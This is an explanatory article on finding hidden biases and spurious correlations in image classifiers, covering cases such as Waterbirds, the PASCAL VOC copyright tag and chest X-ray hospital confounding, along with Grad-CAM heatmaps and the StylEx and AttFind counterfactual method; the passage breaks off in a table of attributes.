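# Finding hidden biases in image classifiers with counterfactual images: StylEx and related methods

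## How image classifiers pick up biases and how people look for them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as cat or dog, pneumonia or no pneumonia, or one of 200 species of bird. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that turn the image into scores. It adjusts millions of internal numbers until the scores match the labels that people gave to a large collection of example images. The procedure favours any feature that predicts the labels in that collection, including features that have nothing to do with the task. For example, a classifier meant to recognise horses can come to depend on a copyright notice in the corner of the photograph.

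A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in a dataset but not in general. A classifier that relies on one without its makers' knowledge has a hidden bias. People often look for hidden biases with heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that most influenced the classifier's score. Other methods edit the image, ideally one visual property (an attribute) at a time, and record how the score changes. StylEx, which researchers at Google published in 2021, is one of these methods, and it automates the search for edits that affect the score. There are doubts about whether image-editing methods can reveal a bias that nobody suspected, and whether computer-generated images are good evidence about a classifier that people will use on real ones.

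### From pixels to a probability

Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger structures such as an ear or a wheel. The last layer produces one raw number per label, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

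$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 2.0 and "dog" a logit of 0.5, the probability of "cat" is about 0.82. With two labels, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, and once that gap is large, widening it barely changes the probability. For example, widening the gap from 6 to 8 raises the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9997. When a classifier is already confident, the effect of an edit is therefore much easier to see in the logit than in the probability.

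During training, the network receives an image with its correct label and is given a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that label. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the animal is a cat and 1.70 if it is a dog. The training procedure then shifts every internal number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the usual precaution against a network that merely memorises its examples in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Developers divide the images into one set for training, one for choosing settings and one for a final test. They use the accuracy on the test set to predict how well the classifier will do on new images, but this prediction is reliable only to the extent that the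 new images resemble the test set.

This procedure doesn't include a definition of a cat. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, traces much of the trouble to the fact that labels specify the right answer but not how to reach it. If the background predicts the label more simply or with less noise than the animal does, the network tends to learn to rely on the background.

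### Why a high test score can hide a bias

In a test set of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 950 might show the animal against its usual background, cows on grass and camels on sand, while the other 50 have the backgrounds swapped. A classifier that uses only the background would get the 950 right and the 50 wrong, scoring 95% overall. A classifier that recognises the animals but errs on one photograph in twenty, whatever the background, would also score 95% overall, but it would get about 95% of the 50 right. Scoring the 50 separately would reveal the difference, but somebody would first have to think of backgrounds and sort the photographs by hand.

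Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with this pattern, known as Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained on the set reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but 60.0% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. That is still well above zero, so the network did use the bird to some extent. It had also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had enough capacity to memorise a few exceptions individually, so training did little to make it learn what they had in common. On photographs of celebrities, with blond or dark hair as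 the label and gender as the correlated attribute, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% for the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues could measure the gap because they had placed the backgrounds themselves and had made a test set with enough of the rare combinations. Ordinary test sets have neither advantage. Developers usually draw them from the same source as the training images. Delzer and Bender (2026), who compare methods for correcting biased classifiers in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that these test sets often contain the same spurious correlation. The accuracy then overstates how well the classifier will do elsewhere, and developers can't detect this from the accuracy alone.

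### The copyright tag and the hospital

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that did very well on this collection. It was a Fisher vector model, an older design than the deep network used for comparison. Heatmaps for "horse" highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The photographs had been collected automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the contest nor its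 participants noticed for many years. Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' faces.

Retellings tend to leave out the deep network. Its heatmaps fell on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its answer, but it had a different shortcut. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the borders, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network used that border as a sign of "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only when they had a program cluster the heatmaps by similarity. Heatmaps can therefore expose an unsuspected bias, at least when the bias occupies its own part of the image.

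Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia detection using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the combined images from these two hospitals. A network trained on images from both reached 0.931 on the combined images and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

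Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Delzer and Bender describe the pneumonia network itself as basing its predictions on hospital-specific markers, but the evidence for that is more indirect. Even the hospital network did not need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Better evidence about pneumonia comes from an experiment that varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount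 Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The pneumonia network did exploit the hospital, but through traces all over the image, so covering the token would probably not have fixed the problem.

The hospital in this case is a confounder, a third factor linked to both the image and the label. It is linked to how the image looks through the scanner, the token and the processing, and to the label through the share of patients who are ill.

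Larger and newer models still pick up these biases. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, identifies a bird called the water ouzel by the water around it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images on 124 types of spurious correlation, and the best closed-source model answered 37.1% correctly. However, the benchmark was built from questions that one such model had already got wrong, and the models of mid-2025 are no longer the strongest.

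### How a heatmap is made

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, a widely known way to make a heatmap using information from the last convolutional layer. That layer's output consists of several hundred small grids called feature maps, which measure 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original study. Each map $A^k$ records how strongly one learned filter responded at each position $(i,j)$ of the image.

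The method first asks how much the logit $y^c$ for the label of interest would rise if the values in a given map rose a little. This is a derivative, and the same machinery that trains the network computes it. Averaging it over all $Z$ cells gives one weight per map. Grad-CAM then adds the maps together according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero, which keeps only the places that speak for the label:

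$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Stretched to the size of the photograph and coloured, $L^c$ is the heatmap.

The sum over $k$ in the second formula also loses information, because it combines filters that may respond to different things, such as a colour, a curved outline or a texture, into a single number per cell. A bright cell over a cat's eye could mean that the classifier uses the colour of the iris, the shape of the pupil or the size of the eye. This is Lang and Mosseri's main complaint about heatmaps in *Introducing StylEx* (2022). Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. They write that the coarse map leaves unclear why the network predicts "tiger cat", and they combine it with a finer pixel-level method that brings out stripes and pointed ears. The sharper map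 helps, but it still only marks pixels, and the viewer has to decide which of their properties mattered. Attributes with no particular location, such as overall brightness, are even harder to read off a map.

An example from Selvaraju and colleagues shows how much interpreting a heatmap depends on the viewer. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers inferred that the network was using gender, counted the training images, and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%, which suggests the inference was right. But a face also shows age, expression,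 make-up and skin colour, and the researchers already knew the stereotype when they inferred that the network was using gender.

There is some doubt about whether heatmaps even show the right parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a cruder, slower test that covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical ordering. Rival methods did worse, at 0.168 to 0.220. Experiments with deliberately planted biases, described in a later section, test more directly whether heatmaps lead people to the right answer.

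### Counterfactual images

Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari confirmed what the heatmap had only suggested, because only the tag was added and the classifier's answer changed. The result is a simple counterfactual image, meaning one edited to show what change would alter the classifier's output. Delzer and Bender add that the change should be minimal, because anything else the edit alters could also explain the new output. To help people find biases, the change must also be visible and leave a believable picture, or nobody could learn anything from it.

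An adversarial example meets the demand for a small change and fails the one for a visible change. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would see no difference, and the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Such an image does flip the answer, but it names no attribute. Anyone who generates counterfactual images has to keep edits of this kind out, since they are often the shortest route to a different answer; how diffusion-based methods do so comes later. An arbitrary photograph of the other class fails in the opposite way. Set a picture of a dog beside a picture of a cat, and the label differs, but so do the ears, the pose, the light and the sofa, and any of them may have moved the score. (Selvaraju and colleagues also use the phrase "counterfactual explanations", for a heatmap of regions that count against a label.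 It involves no edited image.)

People can easily paste a tag onto a photograph, but they can't paste on a slightly rounder pupil or older skin, so they use image generators to make those changes.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The second network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. In one such generator, StyleGAN2, a set of internal numbers called StyleSpace controls the look of the image layer by layer. Raising or lowering one of these numbers, a style coordinate, often changes one attribute and little else in the image, so it gives a candidate edit. An ordinary GAN starts from random numbers, however, so editing a given photograph requires another network, an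 encoder, to find the numbers that reproduce it. Lang and Mosseri also explain that a generator trained without reference to the classifier may leave out details the classifier depends on, such as small deposits in the retina.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, its developers add random noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps, often guided by a text prompt. To edit an existing image, it can start from a version with only some noise added, which preserves the rough layout, and remove the noise under a new prompt. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, edited chest X-rays in this general way. Two radiologists found 93% of 800 edited images realistic. They also found that the edits often added an enlarged heart when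 the prompt had asked for something else. For most of the other conditions requested, 35 to 50% of the images showed one. Cooke and colleagues then showed that every X-ray model they tested changed its scores for conditions the prompt had not requested, and concluded that all of them "likely exhibit shortcut learning". Where the unrequested condition is an enlarged heart, the changed score may be correct, because the edit may have enlarged the heart. This is a weaker explanation for why adding fluid in the lungs would change the score for a hernia.

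### The classifier, the dataset and the world

When an edit shows that a classifier's score depends on some attribute, this is a finding about the classifier, not about the images it learned from, or about horses or disease. Steinmann and colleagues give definitions that distinguish these. Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others exist only in a dataset because of how someone collected it, such as the one between the tags and the horse pictures. They reserve the word "shortcut" for a classifier's use of either kind. PASCAL VOC shows that a correlation in the data doesn't always become a shortcut, since only one of two classifiers depended on the tag even though both had the same tagged photographs.

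Finding out what a classifier uses requires changing its input and watching the output. Finding out what a dataset contains requires counting, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with male doctors. Finding out what is true of the world requires evidence from outside the dataset, since counts within it can mislead. Zech and colleagues warn that their labelling software marked Mount Sinai images as positive more liberally than the other hospitals' labels did, so part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may reflect the labelling and not the patients. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a network from Hill and colleagues that predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, whether people avoid refried beans. That data must have contained some link between image and answer, though nobody supposes that beans affect the knee.

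Lang and Mosseri write that StylEx "explains a classifier, not reality", and the same is true of every method that works by editing images. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the classifier's makers want from it. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the shape of the bird the spurious one. In medicine the aim is clear enough, but doctors may not know all the signs of a disease. An edit may reveal that a diagnostic classifier responds to an attribute no doctor has connected with the disease. That attribute could be an accident of how the hospital took its photographs or a sign of the disease that doctors have overlooked, and the edited image would look the same in both cases.

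## How StylEx works

By 2021, researchers already had a way to make a GAN show what raises a network's score. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used it to study what makes a photograph memorable. They took a network called MemNet, which predicts how well people will remember an image, and a generator called BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $y$, such as "cheeseburger", into a picture. Then they searched for a single direction $\theta$ in which to move $z$ so that the score would rise by any amount $\alpha$ they chose:

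$$T_\theta(z,\alpha)=z+\alpha\theta, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(A(G(T_\theta(z,\alpha),y))-(A(G(z,y))+\alpha)\big)^2\Big]$$

$G$ is the generator and $A$ is the score from MemNet. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared difference between the edited picture's score and its target score, averaged over 400,000 random starting points. Training adjusts only $\theta$, while the generator and MemNet stay fixed.

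In an online memory game, people also recognised more of the repeated pictures as $\alpha$ went up. But the edit changed many things at once. The subject tended to grow, move to the centre and become rounder, while the picture became brighter, more colourful and less cluttered. Goetschalckx and colleagues measured seven properties, and six of them correlated with better recall. Since these properties also correlated with each other, the researchers write that it is hard to say which of them affect memory. They isolated one, the size of the object, by using a network that measures size to train a second direction. This method only works for attributes that somebody has already thought of and can measure. GANalyze also worked only on pictures its generator had made, because it had no encoder to bring in a real photograph.

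*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced StylEx, shows the same problem with a classifier that distinguishes lions from cheetahs. The GANalyze edit changes the classifier's output, but it changes every relevant attribute at once, so a viewer can't tell which ones mattered. Lang and colleagues wanted edits that each change one attribute.

### One number, one attribute

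The method for this came from a study of StyleGAN2 that was not about explaining classifiers. In StyleGAN2, a small network turns random numbers $z$ into a list $w$ of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator then computes its own style coordinates from $w$ by multiplying and adding (an affine transformation). A style coordinate controls how strongly one of the layer's feature maps varies. A generator for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 9,088 style coordinates. Of these, 6,048 act on feature maps, and the other 3,040 act on the conversion to colours and affect only the colouring.

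Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measured how well these numbers match attributes that people would name. They generated 500,000 faces and used 40 ready-made classifiers to label each one for attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick. They computed two scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number affects at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number. The random numbers $z$ scored 0.31 for disentanglement and 0.21 for completeness, the intermediate list $w$ scored 0.54 and 0.57, and the style coordinates scored 0.75 and 0.87.

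Some coordinates are very specific. In the face generator, separate coordinates control whether the ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. Wu and colleagues also looked for coordinates that control 26 named attributes, using 1,000 example images of each. They found at least one clean control for 16 attributes and none for the other ten. Most of the ten tend to occur with another feature in the photographs, such as high cheekbones with smiling, big lips with skin colour, and bags under the eyes with eye size. No single coordinate makes a face younger, although there are separate ones for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. Ten is a slight overcount, because a different search found coordinates for arched and bushy eyebrows that the first had missed. But the 16 successes include earrings, whose coordinate also changes how male or female the face looks.

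This search starts from a named attribute and looks for its coordinate. Someone looking for an unsuspected bias has no attribute to name. StylEx instead starts from the classifier's score and finds the coordinates that change it, and a person then names them.

### Why an ordinary generator is not enough

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns from photographs alone, and it can produce convincing pictures while leaving out some of what the photographs contain. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared 10,000 real images with 10,000 generated ones. They used a network that labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object to measure the total area each kind covered. A generator trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. When the researchers had it reproduce particular photographs, it left out large human figures entirely rather than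 blurring or distorting them. StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, did much better on bedrooms than older designs, but it still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

If a classifier relies on a feature that the generator leaves out, changing the style coordinates can't produce that feature, so no edit will reveal it. The omission is hard to notice because the generated images look fine. In an extreme case, Lang and colleagues trained the generator on retinal photographs without the classifier, and it produced only healthy retinas, so there was no disease to add or remove.

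### The four networks

StylEx consists of four networks, three of which train together. The fourth is the classifier under study, $C$, which stays fixed throughout.

The encoder, $E$, takes a photograph $x$ and returns a list of numbers $w = E(x)$. The paper gives few details of the encoder's design. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, who rebuilt the system from the published model and from correspondence with Lang, report that the encoder has the same architecture as the StyleGAN2 discriminator.

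The generator, $G$, takes $w$ together with the classifier's output for the same photograph, $C(x)$. In the rebuilt version, the classifier's logits are simply extra entries at the end of the list, so with 512 numbers from the encoder and two labels the generator receives 514. Each style coordinate is then a weighted sum of all of them:

$$s_i = a_i \cdot w + b_i \cdot C(x) + c_i$$

where training sets the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ and the constant $c_i$. The generator turns the style coordinates into a reconstruction $x' = G[E(x), C(x)]$. According to Lang and colleagues, feeding in $C(x)$ helps StyleSpace to contain more of the attributes that affect the classifier, because the coordinates can vary directly with its output.

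The discriminator, $D$, is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, as in any GAN. Lang told the replicators, van de Geijn and colleagues, about two ways to train the system. In one, every image starts from the encoder. In the other, encoded photographs alternate with random lists generated as in ordinary StyleGAN2, and only the discriminator's output is used to train on the random ones. The replicators were unsure which method produced the published results.

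### The loss

Training lowers the sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The adversarial term, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, is high when the discriminator recognises the generator's images as fake. It keeps the generator from producing implausible images, such as a blurred average that is rarely far wrong at any one pixel but doesn't look like a photograph.

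The path regularisation term, $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$, comes unchanged from StyleGAN2. It encourages the generator to change the image by a fixed amount for a step of a given size in $w$, regardless of where the step starts or its direction. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) reports that models trained with this term behave more consistently. The term applies to steps in $w$, not to steps in individual style coordinates, so equal steps in two style coordinates can still change the image by very different amounts.

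The reconstruction term, $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$, keeps the output close to the photograph that went in. It has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \|x'-x\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}(x',x) + \|E(x')-E(x)\|_1$$

The first part adds up the differences between the two images pixel by pixel, which keeps the colours and layout close to the original. On its own, it is a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting a striped shirt by one pixel changes many pixel values but hardly changes the picture. The second part, LPIPS, passes both images through a network trained for another task and compares the activity in its layers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that such comparisons agreed with human judgements of similarity much better than older formulas did. This part prevents reconstructions that roughly match in colour but lose texture and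 shape. The third part encodes the reconstruction again and checks that the result matches the first encoding. If the generator did not use some of the numbers in $w$, the encoder could not recover them from $x'$, so this part keeps the meaning of the numbers consistent between the two networks. The paper writes the three parts as a plain sum, but van de Geijn and colleagues list weights of 1 for the pixels and 0.1 for each of the other two.

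A reconstruction can pass all these checks and still lose a small detail that decides the classifier's answer. A few yellow specks in a retina cover hardly any pixels. The classifier term is there to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big] = \sum_k C_k(x')\,\ln\frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)}$$

Here $C_k$ is the probability of label $k$. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose the classifier gives the original photograph 0.9 for "diseased" and 0.1 for "healthy". If the reconstruction has lost the specks and gets 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)+0.8\ln(0.8/0.1)\approx 1.36$. If it has kept them and gets 0.85 and 0.15, the penalty is about 0.01. To lower this penalty, the training procedure must compute how the classifier's output responds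 to small changes in the pixels, so it needs access to the classifier's internals as well as its outputs.

The classifier term does not ensure that details important to the classifier will appear in the generated image, although Lang and Mosseri write that it "guarantees" this. The term uses probabilities, which barely change with the logits once the classifier is confident. If the gap between two logits is 8 for the photograph and 6 for the reconstruction, the penalty is only about 0.003, even though the generator has lost detail that accounted for two logits. A detail can also be lost if it occurs in very few of the training photographs, because leaving it out then adds little to the average penalty.

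The generator could also satisfy the classifier term without producing a useful explanation, by learning to add a faint pattern that changes the classifier's output as an adversarial example does. Such a pattern would hardly raise the reconstruction penalty, and the discriminator might not detect it. None of the four terms directly requires that people be able to see whatever changes the classifier's output, so visibility has to be tested separately. Lang and colleagues ran user studies partly for that reason.

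### AttFind

Once training has finished, the AttFind procedure searches the style coordinates for those that move the classifier. It works on one target label $y$ at a time. For the target "dog", it runs as follows:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not label "dog".
2. For each image $x$ and each style coordinate $s$, make one edited image with the coordinate raised by a fixed amount and one with it lowered. For each edited image $\tilde{x}$, record the change in the "dog" logit, $\Delta[x,s,d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x)$, where $d$ is the direction, $+1$ or $-1$.
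3. Average these changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
4. Set aside any coordinate whose average is positive in both directions.
5. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
6. Remove every image whose "dog" logit that one edit raised by more than a threshold $t$.
7. Go back to step 3 with the images that remain. Stop when there are none left or when the list has reached a set length.

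(The pseudocode in the paper joins the two stopping conditions with "or" where this rule needs "and"; the accompanying text has it right.)

The procedure uses logits because an edit can change the logit a lot while barely changing the probability. The baseline in step 2 is the unedited reconstruction rather than the photograph, because the edited image comes from the generator, and even an unedited reconstruction can score slightly differently from the photograph. Using the photograph as the baseline would include this reconstruction error in every number in the table.

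Step 4 removes coordinates that don't support any simple statement. If larger and smaller pupils both raise the "dog" score, it makes no sense to say that the classifier associates either with dogs. Both edits probably make the animal look less like a normal cat, or damage the picture. Wu and colleagues warn about such damage, having found that when they pushed a coordinate too far, the images became unrealistic and classifiers produced unexpected outputs. The rule can also remove an attribute that the classifier really depends on. For instance, if a classifier treated only medium brightness as typical of cats, AttFind would discard the brightness coordinate.

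Averaging in step 3 has a similar drawback. If longer hair made a classifier judge women younger and men older, the two effects would partly cancel, and the coordinate for hair length would rank low even though it affects the classifier's output for nearly every photograph.

Step 6 is easiest to follow with numbers. The following example is invented. There are four photographs of cats, the target is "dog" and the threshold is 1.0 logit. The table gives the rise in the "dog" logit for three coordinates, each in its better direction; in the opposite direction each one lowers the logit. (The letter C is already taken by the classifier.)

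| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean of all four | Mean of images 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | already selected |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.10 |

AttFind selects A first, with a mean of 0.95. A raises the logit by more than 1.0 in images 1 and 2, so AttFind removes them. On the remaining images, B has a mean of 0.85 and D only 0.10, so AttFind selects B second, although D initially had the higher mean (0.625 versus 0.55). B explains image 3. No coordinate in the table changes the logit for image 4 by more than 0.3, so that image stays unexplained.

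Without the removal, D would have come second, and the first two coordinates would both have been chosen for their effect on images 1 and 2. Removing explained images gives a short list that covers as many images as possible. However, an "explained" image may keep its label, since a rise of 1.0 in one logit need not change it.

A short list with wide coverage may be the wrong goal for someone looking for biases, because it can leave out a spurious attribute when a legitimate one has a stronger effect on the same images. Suppose that A changes the shape of the pupils and D adds a collar. Adding a collar to images 1 and 2 raises the "dog" score by more than one logit, which the classifier's makers would want to know. But pupil shape has a stronger effect on those two images, so the collar falls to the bottom of the list and may never appear. An auditor can avoid this by looking at all the averages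 from the first round instead of the final selection.

AttFind picks the largest of a great many averages, and when there are only a few images, the largest may be partly due to chance. Wu and colleagues found that classifiers gave slightly different logits to images that differed only in the fine texture of the hair and background. Measuring the selected coordinates again on new photographs would show whether the effect holds up.

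### Explaining a single photograph

The list from AttFind shows which attributes most affect the classifier's output on average. For a single photograph, StylEx offers two ways to choose attributes from that list.

Independent selection changes one attribute of the photograph at a time, ranks the attributes by how much each changes the score, and returns the top few as separate edited images. This ranking can differ considerably from the average one. When van de Geijn and colleagues examined a classifier of perceived age, the top four coordinates overall seemed to control skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair. For one man's photograph, the top five were glasses, white hair, how much of the neck is covered, a receding hairline and "shiny white hair". Two of these five involve white hair, so distinct coordinates don't always control distinct attributes.

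StylEx uses subset selection for photographs where no single edit changes the classifier's output much. It makes the most effective edit, keeps it, measures all the remaining attributes again on the edited image, adds the most effective of those, and continues until the classifier's prediction changes. It measures again because the effects of separate edits may not add up. In the invented example, the three coordinates raise the "dog" logit of image 4 by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, but making all three edits might raise it by more or less than 0.5. Testing every combination would find the best set, but 20 attributes have over a million combinations, so StylEx adds one edit at a time and may miss the best set. Lang and colleagues show a diseased leaf for which three edits each changed the score slightly and together changed the prediction to "healthy".

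### When one coordinate changes two things

AttFind lists coordinates and directions, such as "coordinate 412, upwards", without describing what each coordinate changes in the image. A person compares pairs of images with the coordinate low and high, and decides what has changed. Lang and colleagues compare each attribute on the project page to a knob that changes only that attribute, and leave users to infer from the images what it does.

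AttFind changes a coordinate and records how the classifier's score responds. Lang and colleagues describe the average response as an estimate of the "average causal effect", a term from the statistics of cause and effect. That is a fair description of the edit's effect on the classifier, because nothing else differs between the two images. But if the coordinate changes more than one thing in the image, the test can't show which of them moved the score.

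The earring coordinate in the face generator is a real example. If it raised the "female" logit of two classifiers by 1.2, the first might get 1.1 of that from the earrings and 0.1 from the face around them, while the second got 0.1 from the earrings and 1.1 from the face. AttFind would report 1.2 for both, and the viewer, who notices the earrings first, would conclude that both classifiers rely on jewellery. For the second classifier, that would be a false discovery of a bias. The viewer can just as easily miss a bias by giving a harmless name to a coordinate that changes the face conspicuously and also adds a small earring.

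Asking more people doesn't solve this. Lang and colleagues want attributes to be coherent, meaning that a coordinate should change the same thing in every image, rather than dilating the pupils in one and shortening the ears in another. But a coordinate that always adds earrings and softens the jaw is also coherent. Everyone might describe it as "earrings" and be wrong about what the classifier responds to.

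Wu and colleagues developed a way to measure side effects. They edit an image until the output of the classifier for the intended attribute has changed by a set amount, then check how much the outputs of the classifiers for other attributes have changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, edits to single style coordinates had smaller side effects than two earlier editing methods. This check requires a classifier for each possible side effect, so it can't detect one that nobody has thought of. The classifiers used for measurement also have biases. For example, Wu and colleagues show that their lipstick classifier can fail to recognise lipstick on a man.

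The StylEx loss also doesn't reward a coordinate for controlling only one attribute. StylEx relies on coordinates tending to do this anyway, as Wu and colleagues observed in ordinary StyleGAN2 models, which were trained without an encoder or a classifier. The tendency was weakest for attributes that go together in the photographs, which is worrying because hidden biases usually begin with such attributes. In the Waterbirds images, for example, a generator could easily learn to change the bird and the background with the same coordinate. The stronger the spurious correlation, the more likely the classifier is to pick it up, and probably also the harder it is for the generator to separate the two attributes.

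When StylEx suggests that an attribute affects the score but changes another attribute along with it, an edit made outside the generator can sometimes show which one is responsible. Someone could paste an earring onto a face, as with the tag on the Ferrari, and leave the jaw alone. If the score then rises by 1.1, the earring is responsible. This works for objects and marks, but not for attributes that can't be pasted, such as the age of the skin. For those, it may help to find a second coordinate that changes only one of the two attributes and compare the effects.

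### What the search cannot reach

AttFind can only try edits that the generator can make. The classifier term narrows the gap that Bau and colleagues described by penalizing the generator for leaving out something important to the classifier, but the generator can still omit small details when the classifier is confident or the detail is rare. An attribute that the generator can draw must also respond to a single style coordinate to show up in the search. If three coordinates each contribute a little to it, AttFind measures three weak effects and may select none of them. Ten of the 26 attributes that Wu and colleagues tried had no clean control of their own in the first search, so this problem is unlikely to be rare.

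Finding a coordinate that moves the score is therefore much better evidence than not finding one. If no coordinate on the list for an eye classifier looks like eyeliner, the classifier may be ignoring eyeliner, or the generator may have failed to learn it or spread it over several coordinates.

The kind of image also matters. Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on photographs of faces, cats and dogs, wild cats, leaves, retinas and birds, nearly all of which show one subject of a known type. The omissions that Bau and colleagues found were in photographs of churches and bedrooms, which contain many objects in varying arrangements. A copyright tag in a corner, or a token lying beside a patient, is more like those objects than like the shape of a pupil.

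Part of this is easy to check before running AttFind. The auditor can place each photograph beside its unedited reconstruction, as Bau and colleagues did, and look for anything that has disappeared. The auditor can also compare the classifier's logits for the two images, not just its probabilities, which doesn't rely on visual inspection. If the "horse" logit drops by three when StylEx only reconstructs the photograph, the generator has lost something that the classifier uses, and the auditor knows which photographs to examine.

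## Tests and replications of StylEx

Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on seven classifiers in *Explaining in Style*. Two classify faces, one by perceived gender and the other by perceived age. The others tell cats from dogs, sort wild cats by species, separate healthy leaves from sick ones, sort birds into 200 species, and detect diabetic macular edema (DME), a swelling at the centre of the retina in people with diabetes. All seven use MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The paper reports their accuracy as at least 95% but gives no separate figures, and 95% would be very high for the bird classifier.

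The researchers tested whether people could recognise the attributes and tell them apart, and whether editing them changed the classifier's output. They did not test whether StylEx could find a bias that nobody knew about, though the paper names this as a possible use.

### The attributes StylEx found

The supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists the top attributes for six of the classifiers, under names that the researchers gave them:

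| Classifier | Top attributes, in order |
|---|---|
| Perceived age | skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, dark or white hair, thickness and position of the lips, bangs, eye make-up, white or dark facial hair |
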